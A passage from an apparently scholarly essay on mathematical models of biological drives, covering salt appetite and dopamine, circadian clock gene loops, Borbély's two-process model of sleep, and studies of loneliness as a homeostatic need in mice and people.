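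A theory that switches between two equations is less impressive than one that uses the same equation throughout, especially if the modeller chooses between them by checking whether the sign changed. The theory also does not calculate κ from anything measurable in the body. Each appetite also needs its own κ, because otherwise the tone that predicted nothing would also have gained ln κ.

### Storing amounts instead of verdicts

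*Reward Bases* takes a different approach to what the animal stores. The rat learns how much salt follows the lever, and separately how much sugar, water and so on. When it has to choose, it multiplies each amount by a weight, m, for its current need and adds up the results:

V = m(salt) × V(salt) + m(sugar) × V(sugar) + …

In the simulation, the salt lever predicts one unit of salt. During training the salt weight is −1, so the lever is worth −1. In the test the weight is 0.5, so the lever is immediately worth +0.5 without any relearning. The modellers chose 0.5 to match the rats' behaviour, so the model explains why the reversal can be instant but does not predict its size. It also assumes that rats have an innate record specifically for salt.

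The same idea could fix the homeostatic model. Uchida and colleagues' agent already learns to estimate how much sodium each action delivers, but it chooses actions using a separate stored value. If it used the estimate to recalculate each action's reward from its current sodium level before choosing, it could reverse its preference immediately.

A more general method, the successor representation, stores how often each situation is likely to follow every other situation. An animal using it can work out new values after any change in what is rewarding, including changes unrelated to its bodily needs. However, it takes more memory than the reward-bases model. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, it needs 1,296 numbers instead of 108, and both methods adapted equally well when the valuable object changed.

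If the brain keeps separate records, different dopamine neurons might carry prediction errors for different kinds of reward. *Reward Bases* tests this with recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. Seven responded differently to the two foods, even after accounting for how much the monkey liked each portion. Two fired markedly less when a picture predicted the large portion of banana, although this was the monkey's second favourite of the five rewards. A single error signal for all rewards would not produce that response. However, most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two signals, and data from one monkey are limited evidence.

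### Why salt repels an animal that lacks nothing

A simple sum of weighted amounts does not easily explain the rats' original dislike. If the weight for salt is the set point minus the present level, as *Reward Bases* suggests, it should be zero in a rat with normal salt levels, and the salt lever should be neutral. A weight of −1 would mean that the rat already had too much salt.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, have a better explanation. They define the value of an outcome as

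U = mr − r²/2

where m is the deficit and r is the size of the outcome. This is exactly half the reward that Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives when drive is the square of the deficit. The first part, mr, is the benefit of reducing the deficit, and the second is a cost that grows with the size of the portion. At zero deficit only the cost remains, so any salt is bad. With their values of r = 0.5 and a slight deficit of 0.2, salt is worth −0.025. At a deficit of 2 it is worth +0.875.

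They also propose that the brain might do this calculation in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help select actions. A "Go" pathway there promotes actions and a "Nogo" pathway holds them back. In the model, connections in the Go pathway learn r and those in the Nogo pathway learn r²/2. A larger deficit raises the background level of dopamine, which strengthens Go and weakens Nogo, so the same learned connections can produce avoidance in one state and approach in another. The simulation reproduced the result of an earlier experiment by Berridge and Jay Schulkin, in which salt-deficient rats drank more of a flavour that had been paired with salt but no more of one that had been paired with fructose.

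The model is weakest in its account of learning. In the simulations, the two pathways acquired the correct values only when the agent had received the same reward at several levels of need, but the rats had learned about salt at only one level. When need was fixed at a low level, the agent learned mainly the negative consequences, which makes an immediate reversal harder to explain.

The equations make different predictions for several strengths of salt. Suppose three cues predict 1, 2 and 3 units, and normal rats dislike the strongest most. The table gives each cue's value after the rats become deficient, with ln κ = 3, a salt weight of 0.5 and a deficit of 2. It assumes the rats have learned the amounts correctly.

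| Cue | Additive κ | Reward bases | Basal-ganglia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 units | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 units | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first model predicts that a salt-deprived rat will prefer the weakest of the three salt solutions, the second predicts the strongest, and the third predicts the middle one. The rats would need a moderate deficit, because the basal-ganglia model also predicts a preference for the strongest solution when the deficit is very large. All three solutions would have to be salty enough to repel a normal rat, since animals with no deficit may accept dilute saltwater.

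### What dopamine adds

Recordings of dopamine in rats also distinguish the models, but they do not all support the same one. Jackson Cone and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted salt, training some while they were salt-deficient and others while their salt levels were normal. As van Swieten and Bogacz describe the results, rats trained while deficient had a dopamine response to the cue when they were tested while deficient again. Rats trained with normal salt levels and then made deficient had a dopamine response to the salt itself but hardly any to the cue, as if they had not learned that it predicted salt.

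The basal-ganglia model can reproduce Cone's result because a small need also shrinks the prediction error, which slows learning. This would also explain why fish prefer an option they learned about while hungry, even when they are full. Adding ln κ cannot reproduce Cone's result, because it raises the cue's value however little the rat has learned. The weights that *Reward Bases* uses for the salt lever do not fit the result either, because they imply a clear response to the cue.

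Yet Robinson and Berridge's rats had also trained with normal salt levels, and they approached the salt lever at once. In a different experiment, dopamine did respond immediately to a change in need. Rats learned that one lever usually brought food and another sugar solution, and then ate or drank one of the two until they were full. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for that reward produced a smaller dopamine response than the other lever. *Reward Bases* reproduces this result. Researchers could try to resolve the conflict by training rats with normal salt levels, making them salt-deficient, and recording both dopamine and behaviour when the salt cue first appears. If the rats approached without a dopamine response, some other signal would have to cause the reversal.

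There is evidence that salt appetite can do without dopamine in one important place, but midbrain dopamine neurons do register salt's change from bad to good. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded these neurons in six rats. When the rats had normal salt levels, the taste of salt reduced the neurons' activity below its resting level. When the rats were deficient, salt produced larger peaks than sugar did.

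The researchers then injected a drug that blocks dopamine receptors into the nucleus accumbens of six rats. Salt-deficient rats drank as much saltwater as before. Six animals are too few to rule out a small effect, but the same dose reduced how much water they drank, so the drug was evidently working. In earlier studies, salt appetite survived even the destruction of dopamine nerve endings throughout the brain, whereas rats that lose nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food.

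Shutting down the nucleus accumbens altogether had a larger effect. The rats began fewer bouts of licking saltwater, though each bout lasted about as long as before. Salt-deficient rats still averaged 323 licks of saltwater in an hour, compared with about four licks of plain water. Verharen and colleagues suggest that salt matters so much for survival that several brain circuits can support the appetite for it.

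Their result does not settle whether incentive salience depends on dopamine. Dopamine seems to matter most for effort and learning, and their rats needed neither to drink from a familiar bottle of saltwater in front of them. Robinson and Berridge's rats, by contrast, responded to a lever before any salt arrived. Giving newly salt-deficient rats the same drug before they first see the lever would test whether that response needs dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

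## The daily clock and the need for sleep

Sleepiness depends on both the time of day and how long an animal has been awake, whereas a salt-deficient rat wants salt at any hour. Someone who stays up all night and through the next day often feels sleepier at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m., despite having been awake twelve hours longer by then. A model of sleep therefore has to include both a daily clock and a need for sleep that builds up with time awake.

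### Circuits that make their own rhythm

A pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm or an ordered sequence without a rhythmic input. Swallowing depends on one, and nobody has to learn the sequence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) describes how a brainstem circuit activates dozens of head muscles in a precise order, while signals about breathing adjust the timing so that food stays out of the airway.

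Many pattern generators for movement consist of two groups of neurons, called half-centres, that inhibit each other and take turns firing. *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* (Hasenhuetl, Sarnataro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Clione*, a sea slug that swims using a two-neuron circuit of this kind.

The brain's master clock, a small part of the hypothalamus called the suprachiasmatic nucleus, also makes its own rhythm, but each cycle lasts about a day. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* (Van Drunen and Eckel-Mahan, 2021) recounts that in 1972 two research groups destroyed the nucleus in rats, which then lost their daily rhythms of movement and drinking. Researchers later restored the rhythm in hamsters with damaged clocks by grafting in the same tissue from a fetus. Slices of the nucleus can keep time in a dish for weeks or months. Each of its roughly 20,000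 neurons can keep time on its own, so the basic mechanism must be inside the cell.

### A loop of genes

Two proteins, CLOCK and BMAL1, join and switch on the *Period* and *Cryptochrome* genes. The cell uses these genes to make PER and CRY proteins, which enter the nucleus and block CLOCK and BMAL1, so the cell stops making PER and CRY. Enzymes gradually break down PER and CRY until they no longer block CLOCK and BMAL1, and the cycle starts again.

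Brian Goodwin wrote down equations for a loop like this in 1965, before anyone knew which genes were involved. In the version that clock researchers use, M is the amount of messenger RNA (the working copy of the gene), C is the repressor protein outside the nucleus, and R is the repressor inside it:

dM/dt = α₁ · f(R) − βM

dC/dt = α₂M − βC

dR/dt = α₃C − βR

f(R) = 1 / (1 + (R/K)ᴺ)

The α's are production rates, and β is the rate at which each substance disappears, here the same for all three. The repression function f(R) is close to 1 when there is little repressor and falls towards 0 as R rises above K. The exponent N sets how steeply it falls.

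A negative feedback loop needs a delay and steep repression to produce a rhythm. If the repressor acted immediately, production would settle at a steady level, as a room's temperature does with a good thermostat. With a delay, the repressor keeps building up after there is enough of it and stays low after there is too little. Repression must be steep because each step in the chain smooths out the ups and downs.

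A short calculation shows how steep the repression must be. Suppose all three substances rise and fall slightly around their balance point. For the rhythm to sustain itself, the three steps together must delay the signal by half a cycle, or a sixth of a cycle each. A step with that much delay passes on only half of the percentage change it receives, so three steps pass on an eighth. Repression has to make up the loss, so a 1 per cent rise in R must cut production by more than 8 per cent. The steepness of f(R), measured this way, is always less than the exponent N, so N must be greater than 8 or the oscillations die out. *The Goodwin Model* credits Griffith with proving this in 1968.

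An exponent of 8 is hard to justify biologically, since N often represents the number of molecules that must act together. Kim (2016), in *Protein sequestration versus Hill-type repression in circadian clock models*, explains that extra steps lower the exponent needed. With four steps, each delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and passes on 71 per cent of the change, so repression only has to multiply the change by 4. Most later models of this type use an exponent of about 4, together with extra steps or a limit on how fast the cell can break down the repressor.

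### Repression by binding

Jae Kyoung Kim and Daniel Forger proposed a different source of steepness in 2012. In their model, each repressor binds to one activator and disables it. If A is the total amount of activator and binding is very tight, the active fraction is

f(R) = 1 − R/A when R is less than A, and 0 otherwise

The number of active activator molecules falls in a straight line as the amount of repressor, R, rises towards the amount of activator, A, but the rhythm depends on the percentage change. When R is half of A, a 1 per cent rise in R removes 1 per cent of the active molecules. When R is 90 per cent of A, few active molecules remain, and the same rise removes 9 per cent of them. The loop can therefore oscillate without a large exponent, provided that the cell contains nearly equal amounts of repressor and activator.

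Kim cites evidence that rhythms in mouse cells grow stronger as the ratio approaches one to one. The model also fits the behavior of connected clock cells. When researchers separated the neurons of the master clock, individual periods varied much more than in intact tissue, but the average hardly changed (22.7 hours, compared with 23.3 in intact tissue). Many models with Goodwin's form of repression wrongly predict that connecting the cells will move their shared period three to six hours away from the average, while the binding models predict that it will stay close.

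However, the original model requires implausibly tight binding. Yao, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Mathematical analysis of robustness of oscillations in models of the mammalian circadian clock* that it needs a dissociation constant of 0.04 nanomolar or less (a lower number means tighter binding), whereas a realistic value would be 1 to 10. With a longer chain and a limit on the rate of breakdown, the model works with a constant of up to about 2 nanomolar.

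Measurements of the proteins raise further doubts. In *Quantitative measures of clock protein dynamics in the mouse suprachiasmatic nucleus*, Smyllie, Koch and colleagues (2025) attached fluorescent labels to three clock proteins and filmed slices of the master clock. Even at its peak, the repressor PER2 was less than half as abundant as BMAL1. PER2 also peaked more than six hours before CRY1, although the two work together in the standard account.

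*CRYing for balance* (Brunner, 2025) points out that nobody measured the other two repressors, PER1 and CRY2, so the total number of repressors might still be sufficient. It also describes evidence that the repressors help an enzyme modify CLOCK so that it comes off the DNA. In that case, one repressor complex could disable several activators in turn, and the cell would not need equal numbers of the two. Delayed negative feedback remains a good explanation of the rhythm, but what makes the feedback steep is still uncertain.

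### How light resets the clock

A clock that runs slightly fast or slow needs regular correction, which light can provide. Certain cells in the retina contain a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, and send signals directly to the master clock. In people, light in the evening and early night delays the clock, while light late in the night and in the morning advances it. A phase response curve plots this shift against the time of the stimulus.

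Modellers can calculate such a curve by giving a simulated clock a brief pulse at many points in its cycle. *Circadian Clock Model with Sequestration Repression Motif* (2025) did this at 100 points for the Goodwin model, which showed delays in one part of the cycle and advances in another. The paper's own model, based on protein binding, showed large advances in a short window and almost no delays. Two models that produce a daily rhythm can therefore differ in how it resets.

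Richard Kronauer developed the standard equations for the human response to light, and Forger and others refined them. These models treat the clock as an oscillator that returns to its usual rhythm after a disturbance, and they leave out the genes. One part represents the eye's response, which weakens as the light continues. Its output pushes the oscillator by an amount that depends on the time in the cycle. The models can therefore account for the light's brightness, duration and timing.

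In early experiments, people living without clocks or daylight typically settled into a 25-hour cycle, but they could switch on lamps late in their day, which delays the body clock. In experiments that controlled the light more carefully, the average period was about 24.2 hours, so a typical person's body clock must advance by about 12 minutes a day to stay in step with the 24-hour day.

Suppose someone flies from New York to Paris, where it is six hours later, and suppose light switches from delaying their clock to advancing it at 4 a.m. body time. On the first day, that is 10 a.m. in Paris, so bright light at 8 a.m. delays the clock when it needs to advance, while light in the late morning advances it. If well-timed light can shift the clock by an hour a day, the clock's natural drift of 0.2 hours a day reduces the advance to 0.8 hours, and adjusting takes seven and a half days. After the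 flight home, the drift adds to the shift, so the clock moves 1.2 hours a day and adjusting takes five days.

### Sleep pressure and its two thresholds

The clock can explain why people tend to sleep at night, but not why they sleep more deeply after a night without sleep. Alexander Borbély's two-process model, published in 1982, adds a second quantity, sleep pressure, which rises while people are awake and falls while they sleep. *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the idea to an experiment with rats.

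Borbély and a colleague kept rats awake for 24 hours, then let them sleep at the start of their normal active period. They measured sleep pressure by its usual marker, slow-wave activity, which is the strength of the slow electrical waves in the brain during non-REM sleep. Slow-wave activity rose immediately and again 12 hours later, when the rats would normally have slept. The first rise reflected the lost sleep, and the timing of the second suggested that the clock had postponed some of the recovery.

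In a later experiment, people stayed awake for 40.5 hours. Their slow-wave activity started higher than usual when they finally slept, but fell along an exponential curve with the same time constant as on an ordinary night. Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély used data of this kind to fit the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, with time in hours, sleep pressure S follows

awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) · e^(−t/18.2)

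asleep: S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/4.2)

where S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period. A person falls asleep when S reaches an upper threshold and wakes when it reaches a lower one. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, illustrate the model with these values:

upper threshold = 0.67 + 0.12C

lower threshold = 0.17 + 0.12C

C is the clock's signal for wakefulness, a wave that moves between −1 and 1 every 24 hours. If C stayed at zero, sleep would last 4.2 × ln(0.67/0.17) = 5.8 hours and waking would last 16.8 hours, for a cycle of 22.6 hours. The clock lengthens the cycle to 24 hours by moving both thresholds up and down.

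The table shows the results if C is a simple cosine wave with its lowest point at 4 a.m. The person normally sleeps from about 11:30 p.m. to 7:25 a.m.

| Situation | Hours awake beforehand | Pressure at bedtime | Hours asleep | Waking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 16.1 | 0.63 | 7.9 | 7:25 a.m. |
| Night lost, then bed at 7:25 a.m. | 24 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 12:15 p.m. |
| Night lost, then bed at the next usual bedtime | 40.1 | 0.90 | 8.7 | 8:10 a.m. |

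Someone who goes to bed in the morning after a night awake sleeps for only 4.9 hours, even though sleep pressure is higher than usual, because the lower threshold is rising and soon meets the falling pressure. Night-shift workers face a similar problem. Someone who waits until the next evening has lost nearly eight hours of sleep but sleeps less than an hour longer than normal. In the model, this small increase is enough for recovery because pressure falls fastest when it is high.

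### The switch between sleep and waking

Skeldon and Dijk acknowledge that nobody has found a physiological counterpart of the thresholds. The original modellers chose them to reproduce human sleep patterns. Later findings in neuroscience suggested where they might come from. Sleep-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus and wake-promoting neurons in and near the brainstem inhibit each other, so both sleep and waking are stable until the combined signal from sleep pressure and the clock changes enough to cause a switch.

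Phillips and Robinson turned this arrangement into equations in 2007. In a simplified notation, V is the average voltage of a group of neurons and Q is its firing rate, which rises steeply as V increases:

τ · dV(sleep)/dt = −V(sleep) − a · Q(wake) + h · S − c · C + d

τ · dV(wake)/dt = −V(wake) − b · Q(sleep) + w

χ · dS/dt = −S + μ · Q(wake)

The terms with a and b represent the mutual inhibition. Sleep pressure excites the sleep neurons with strength h, the clock's waking signal inhibits them with strength c, and d and w are constant inputs. While the wake neurons fire, sleep pressure builds at a rate that depends on μ and χ. The voltages adjust quickly because τ is short, while sleep pressure changes over hours.

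Skeldon, Dijk and Derks (2014), in *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics*, showed that these equations contain the two-process model. Suppose each group is either silent or fires at a fixed rate Q, and that the sleep neurons need a voltage of θ to fire. During sleep, the wake neurons are silent, so the sleep neurons stop when h · S − c · C + d falls to θ. During waking, the sleep neurons must also overcome the inhibition a · Q. Solving for S gives

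lower threshold = (θ − d + c · C) / h

upper threshold = (θ − d + a · Q + c · C) / h

Both thresholds move with the clock, as in the two-process model, and the gap between them is a · Q / h. The physical meaning of the gap is therefore how strongly the wake neurons inhibit the sleep neurons. Stronger inhibition allows longer periods of waking, followed by longer sleep.

The equations also suggest that once pressure passes the upper threshold, a person can stay awake only if something else, such as an urgent task, gives the wake neurons extra input. Skeldon and colleagues relate this "wake effort" to how far pressure exceeds the clock's signal. In the sleepless night above, pressure is 0.16 above the upper threshold at 4 a.m. but only 0.06 above it at 4 p.m. the next day. Pressure rises from 0.71 to 0.85 over those hours, but the threshold rises more, which would explain why the afternoon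 feels easier.

### How well the models predict sleep

One important prediction of the model was that sleep pressure and the clock are separate processes. Borbély's group destroyed the master clock in animals and then deprived them of sleep. The animals had no daily rhythm, but they still had more slow-wave sleep after being kept awake, as predicted.

In people, researchers can separate the two processes with forced desynchrony, a schedule so much longer or shorter than 24 hours that the clock cannot adjust to it. People then sleep at every point in the clock's cycle. Derk-Jan Dijk and Charles Czeisler used this method in 1995 and confirmed the main claims of the model. They also found that the clock's daily rhythm of waking disappears when sleep pressure is high. The basic equations do not predict this, because in them the clock moves the thresholds by the same amount at every level of pressure.

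The model also explains why some species and young children sleep several times a day. In mice, sleep pressure reportedly rises with a time constant of 8.3 hours and falls with one of 1.7 hours. With the human thresholds and no clock, these would give a cycle of about 10 hours instead of 22.6. In young children, if this natural cycle lengthens gradually, naps should disappear irregularly. A child moving from three sleeps a day (one at night and two naps) to two should at first have only an occasional day with two sleeps, and near the end only an occasional day with three. Skeldon and Dijk cite a study that followed four infants for 179 to 546 days and found that changes in sleep pressure played a major role, though the infants differed considerably.

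Other successes are less convincing because the modeller can adjust the parameters afterwards to fit the data. Some people living without time cues began to sleep only once every two days. The two-process model can reproduce this if the modeller raises the upper threshold, reduces the lower one or slows the changes in sleep pressure, and we cannot tell from sleep times alone which is correct. The time constants are uncertain for the same reason. Phillips and Robinson use about 45 hours for both the rise and the fall and still obtain realistic sleep.

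The original model also does not produce the alternation between REM and non-REM sleep. Because its sleep pressure falls steadily, it cannot explain why slow waves sometimes return near the end of a very long sleep. It has no light input, so it assumes the clock is already set to the local day. *Method to determine whether sleep phenotypes are driven by endogenous circadian rhythms* adds a light-sensitive clock to the two processes. Skeldon and Dijk report that versions fitted to individuals capture their average sleep times and durations. This is useful, but fitting an average is easier than predicting when someone will fall asleep on a particular night.

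### What sleep pressure is made of

For decades, researchers modeled sleep pressure as a number in an equation without agreeing on its physical basis. Many things change in a brain that stays awake, and it is hard to tell which changes cause sleepiness. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in about two dozen neurons that put fruit flies to sleep.

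Researchers kept flies awake for 12 hours overnight and compared gene activity in their individual brain cells with that in the brain cells of rested flies. In the sleep neurons, the genes that became more active were mostly ones that mitochondria use to produce energy. They did not find this pattern in the other cells they examined.

Mitochondria take electrons from food and pass them along a chain to oxygen, using the energy to make ATP, the cell's fuel. The sleep neurons fire relatively little while a fly is awake, so they use little ATP, but electrons keep arriving. Some of the surplus electrons leak out and form reactive oxygen molecules, which damage fats in the cell's membranes. The damaged fats affect a potassium channel so that the neurons fire more readily, and their firing brings on sleep.

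Several experiments support this chain of causes. ATP in the sleep neurons was about 20% higher after a night without sleep than after rest. When the researchers made the mitochondria use up electrons without producing ATP, the flies slept less. When they added a light-driven pump that powered ATP production, more electrons were left over and the flies slept more. In an earlier experiment, giving the electrons a safe alternative exit reduced the need for sleep.

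Sleep loss also broke the mitochondria into smaller pieces, but they recovered after sleep. When researchers forced the mitochondria to fragment, flies slept less and no longer slept extra after a lost night. Making the mitochondria fuse had the opposite effect. The same changes in two other types of neuron did not affect sleep. This is strong evidence for a cause of sleep pressure in flies, because the researchers changed the proposed cause directly and in both directions.

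The evidence for mammals is indirect. Sarnataro and colleagues note that severe tiredness is common in people with mitochondrial disease, and that the AgRP neurons that drive hunger in mice also depend on mitochondria fusing and dividing. They suggest that hunger and sleep pressure both originate in mitochondria. But nobody has yet shown that an electron surplus sets the level of slow-wave activity that Borbély measured in people.

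Hasenhuetl and colleagues (2026) found that the same fly neurons form a pattern generator. The neurons on the left and right sides of the brain inhibit each other and take turns firing, in a cycle of about two seconds. The resulting slow waves continue during sleep and waking and grow stronger as the need for sleep increases. When the researchers used light to make the neurons fire in bursts, the flies fell asleep. The same number of light pulses spread evenly over time had little or no effect.

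The strength of these waves can represent any level of sleep pressure, but a fly is either asleep or awake. Hasenhuetl and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism must turn the graded signal into one of these two states. Mutual inhibition of the kind Phillips and Robinson describe could do this, though they based their model on mammals.

### A second clock for meals

The master clock does not control every daily rhythm. If rats get food at only one time of day, they become active two or three hours before it arrives, and they still do this after researchers destroy the master clock. Van Drunen and Eckel-Mahan describe an earlier sign of a separate clock. In 1955 Meyer-Lohmann kept mice in constant darkness and fed them once a day. Their general activity followed a cycle shorter than 24 hours, but their anticipation of food stayed on a 24-hour schedule.

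Researchers have not located this second clock. Mice still seem to anticipate meals after losing most of the clock protein BMAL1 from the forebrain, hypothalamus and master clock. But mice lacking BMAL1 throughout the nervous system could not adjust to a feeding schedule, which suggests that the clock is somewhere there. Destroying AgRP neurons in newborn mice reduces anticipation, but rats still anticipate meals after damage to a related group of neurons. Several regions may work together, so removing any one of them might only weaken the rhythm.

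Anticipating meals is another example of allostasis, and a model of hunger that leaves out the time of day will mispredict the timing of the search for food.

### Why there is nothing to maximise

Sleep is the best-modelled of the basic drives. Researchers can record when an animal sleeps far more easily than they can measure what it wants, and slow-wave activity provides a separate measure of its need for sleep. The equations predict times in hours, and experiments can disturb the daily clock and sleep pressure independently. Researchers have identified many of the genes and neurons involved, though the details are disputed.

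However, none of these equations contains a reward. They specify how sleep pressure, the clock and the neurons change over time, and crossing a threshold triggers sleep. No state of the clock is better or worse than another, and the clock would fail if it stayed in any one of them.

A modeller could try to add a reward by treating sleep pressure as a drive with a set point of zero, using Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Every hour awake would then count as a loss, and an agent that discounted the future would do best to sleep until another need became strong enough to wake it. In the two-process model, people instead wake when sleep pressure meets a threshold that the clock is raising, and on an ordinary morning the pressure is still about 0.09 at that point.

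Skeldon and Dijk also mention the possibility of picturing sleep and waking as two valleys in a landscape, with the brain rolling downhill into one or the other. In a mathematical sense, the brain then minimises its height in the landscape. But sleep pressure and the clock keep reshaping the landscape, and the height shows only how stable each state is, not how much the animal values being in it.

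People trade sleep for other things, such as work, company or a long film. The sleep models can represent this by raising the upper threshold, but they do not predict how far each of these will raise it. To find out, researchers would have to measure what people will give up for an hour of sleep at different times of day and after different lengths of time awake.

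## The need for company: can loneliness be modelled like hunger?

Several neuroscientists now argue that the need for company is homeostatic, with loneliness playing the role of hunger. Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less or worse social contact than they want. It differs from isolation, which just means being alone. In Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, the neuroscientist Kay Tye points out that a person can feel lonely at a party or fine alone in an office.

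### A detector, a preferred level and a response

Matthews and Tye (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis*, modelled the regulation of social contact on a thermostat. A detector senses how much contact an animal has and how good it is, a control centre compares this with a preferred level, and effectors close the gap, for instance by making the animal approach others. They argue that animals need such a system because a solitary animal has no protection from predators and no help in finding food. Even in a safe laboratory, mice, rats and ants live longer with company.

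The proposal grew partly out of an experiment on dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region near the top of the brainstem. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* reports that the excitatory connections onto these neurons were stronger after male mice had spent 24 hours alone. Stimulating the neurons made mice more sociable, but the mice also avoided the stimulation. Silencing the neurons made mice less sociable only if the mice had been alone beforehand. These results are roughly what Hull would have expected of a drive.

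Lee, Chen and Tye (2021), in *The neural circuitry of social homeostasis*, add a rule for what the detector computes. They define "social utility" as the quantity of contact multiplied by its quality. Better quality always helps, but more contact helps only until the animal is crowded. Nobody can yet put numbers into this rule, because quality depends on who the companion is, their age, sex and rank, and how the two have got on before. Lee and colleagues contrast this with body temperature, which can be measured as a single number with a thermometer.

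At this stage the theory was a diagram. Matthews and Tye wrote that they could only speculate about which neurons did each job. As late as 2024, the NIH grant summary for a Duke University project, *Establishing Neural Control Systems for Social Homeostasis*, called the term a "conceptual placeholder".

### Neurons for isolation and reunion

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has since found good candidates for some of the parts. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. They used females because males that have been alone may fight or try to mate.

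The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards. The effect was detectable within hours and grew until day five. It appeared in all six strains tested but was much stronger in some than in others. The isolated mice did not investigate objects more or become more anxious, so they were not just generally excited.

The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet promptly when its sister returned, and became active again when she left. A second group did the opposite. In the two strains they recorded from, the isolation neurons were more active in mice that later sought more contact.

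Stimulating or silencing each group gave these results:

| Neurons | Stimulated | Silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Mice that already had company sought more of it, and avoided the place where the stimulation happened | Isolated mice sought less contact |
| Reunion | Isolated mice sought less contact, and mice preferred the place where the stimulation happened | No increase in contact |

The bottom right-hand result is unexpected, because silencing reunion neurons should have prolonged the contact if they signal that a mouse has had enough company. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the neurons, or that other signals also produce satisfaction. The wiring is consistent with the neurons having this role. About 80 per cent of them are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company can switch the isolation signal off.

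The isolation neurons behave much like AgRP neurons. When the researchers stimulated them before a reunion and then stopped, the mice still sought extra contact, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The need for company therefore seems to persist after the stimulation ends, as hunger does and thirst apparently does not.

The need for company seems to build up and disappear more like sleep pressure than hunger. An animal that misses several meals is short of a definite number of calories, but one hour of company satisfied mice that had been alone for five days. Borbély's equations for sleep would be a natural starting point for a model. If the need reached 95 per cent of its maximum in five days and an hour together removed 95 per cent of it, the time constants would be about 40 hours for the rise and 20 minutes for the fall. These figures are only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues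 report correlations and not an equation of this kind.

Social need also affects appetite, but the direction is unclear. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight, and that stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the arcuate nucleus made mice eat less. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that a short period of isolation made mice eat more, and that the mice that ate most were also the most sociable afterwards. Anyone modelling hunger and social need on separate axes would need to know whether social need increases or decreases hunger.

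### What the mouse measures

Liu and colleagues removed mice's senses one at a time to find out how a mouse knows it is alone. Mice that were blind or could not detect pheromones responded to isolation much as other mice did. When a perforated screen separated sisters for three days, so that they could hear and smell each other but not touch, they sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone.

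Touch was the remaining candidate, and a drug that dulls it made the mice take longer to be satisfied by a reunion. The researchers also let isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 crossings the mice sought less contact with their sisters, while crossing a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

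Like saccharin, the cloth produces a sensation that usually comes with something the animal needs. The brain responds to that sensation, so either one can partly replace the thing itself.

Mice that lacked certain touch neurons from early in life sought less company after isolation than normal mice did. This result is harder to interpret, because if a lack of touch creates the need for company, one might expect these mice to be permanently lonely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mice were less able to tell whether they had company. Touch may also be much of what makes company pleasant, so mice that feel less of it would have less reason to seek others out.

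Touch may not be the main signal in every mouse. The strain with the strongest response to isolation preferred the cloth tunnel after a day alone, but a strain with a weaker response showed no preference even after longer isolation. People can feel less lonely after a telephone call, which involves no touch, so the human detector must measure more than touch.

### A day alone and a day without food

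Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the comparison with hunger directly in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 40 each spent one day alone in a room from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without a phone, email or fiction to read. On another day they went without food for the same ten hours, and on a third day they had no restrictions. Each evening their brains were scanned while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers.

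After the day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than they had in the morning. On a scale from 0 to 100, their craving for company averaged 66, and their craving for food after the fast averaged 80. The researchers focused on the part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. When they defined this region by anatomy, it responded more strongly to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, but its response to social pictures was not significantly stronger after isolation than after fasting. When they defined it by the spots in each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty, both effects were significant.

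Neither kind of deprivation raised the midbrain response significantly above its level on the unrestricted day. Most of the difference came from weaker responses to whatever the person had *not* been deprived of, which suggests that deprivation narrows motivation instead of just strengthening it. Something similar may happen in mice, where activating AgRP neurons reduced the dopamine response to cocaine. This makes the scans a weak measure of either craving, but it isn't evidence against the analogy with hunger, because responses to the food pictures followed the same pattern.

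The evidence that the two cravings look alike in the brain is also modest. The researchers trained a program to distinguish responses to food from responses to flowers after the fast, then tested it on responses to social pictures and flowers. It was right 54 per cent of the time after isolation and 53 per cent on the unrestricted day, when guessing would give 50. Outside the midbrain, the cravings mostly involved different areas. The participants only looked at pictures, so the experiment does not show how hard they would have worked for company. The researchers also excluded people who lived alone or already felt very lonely.

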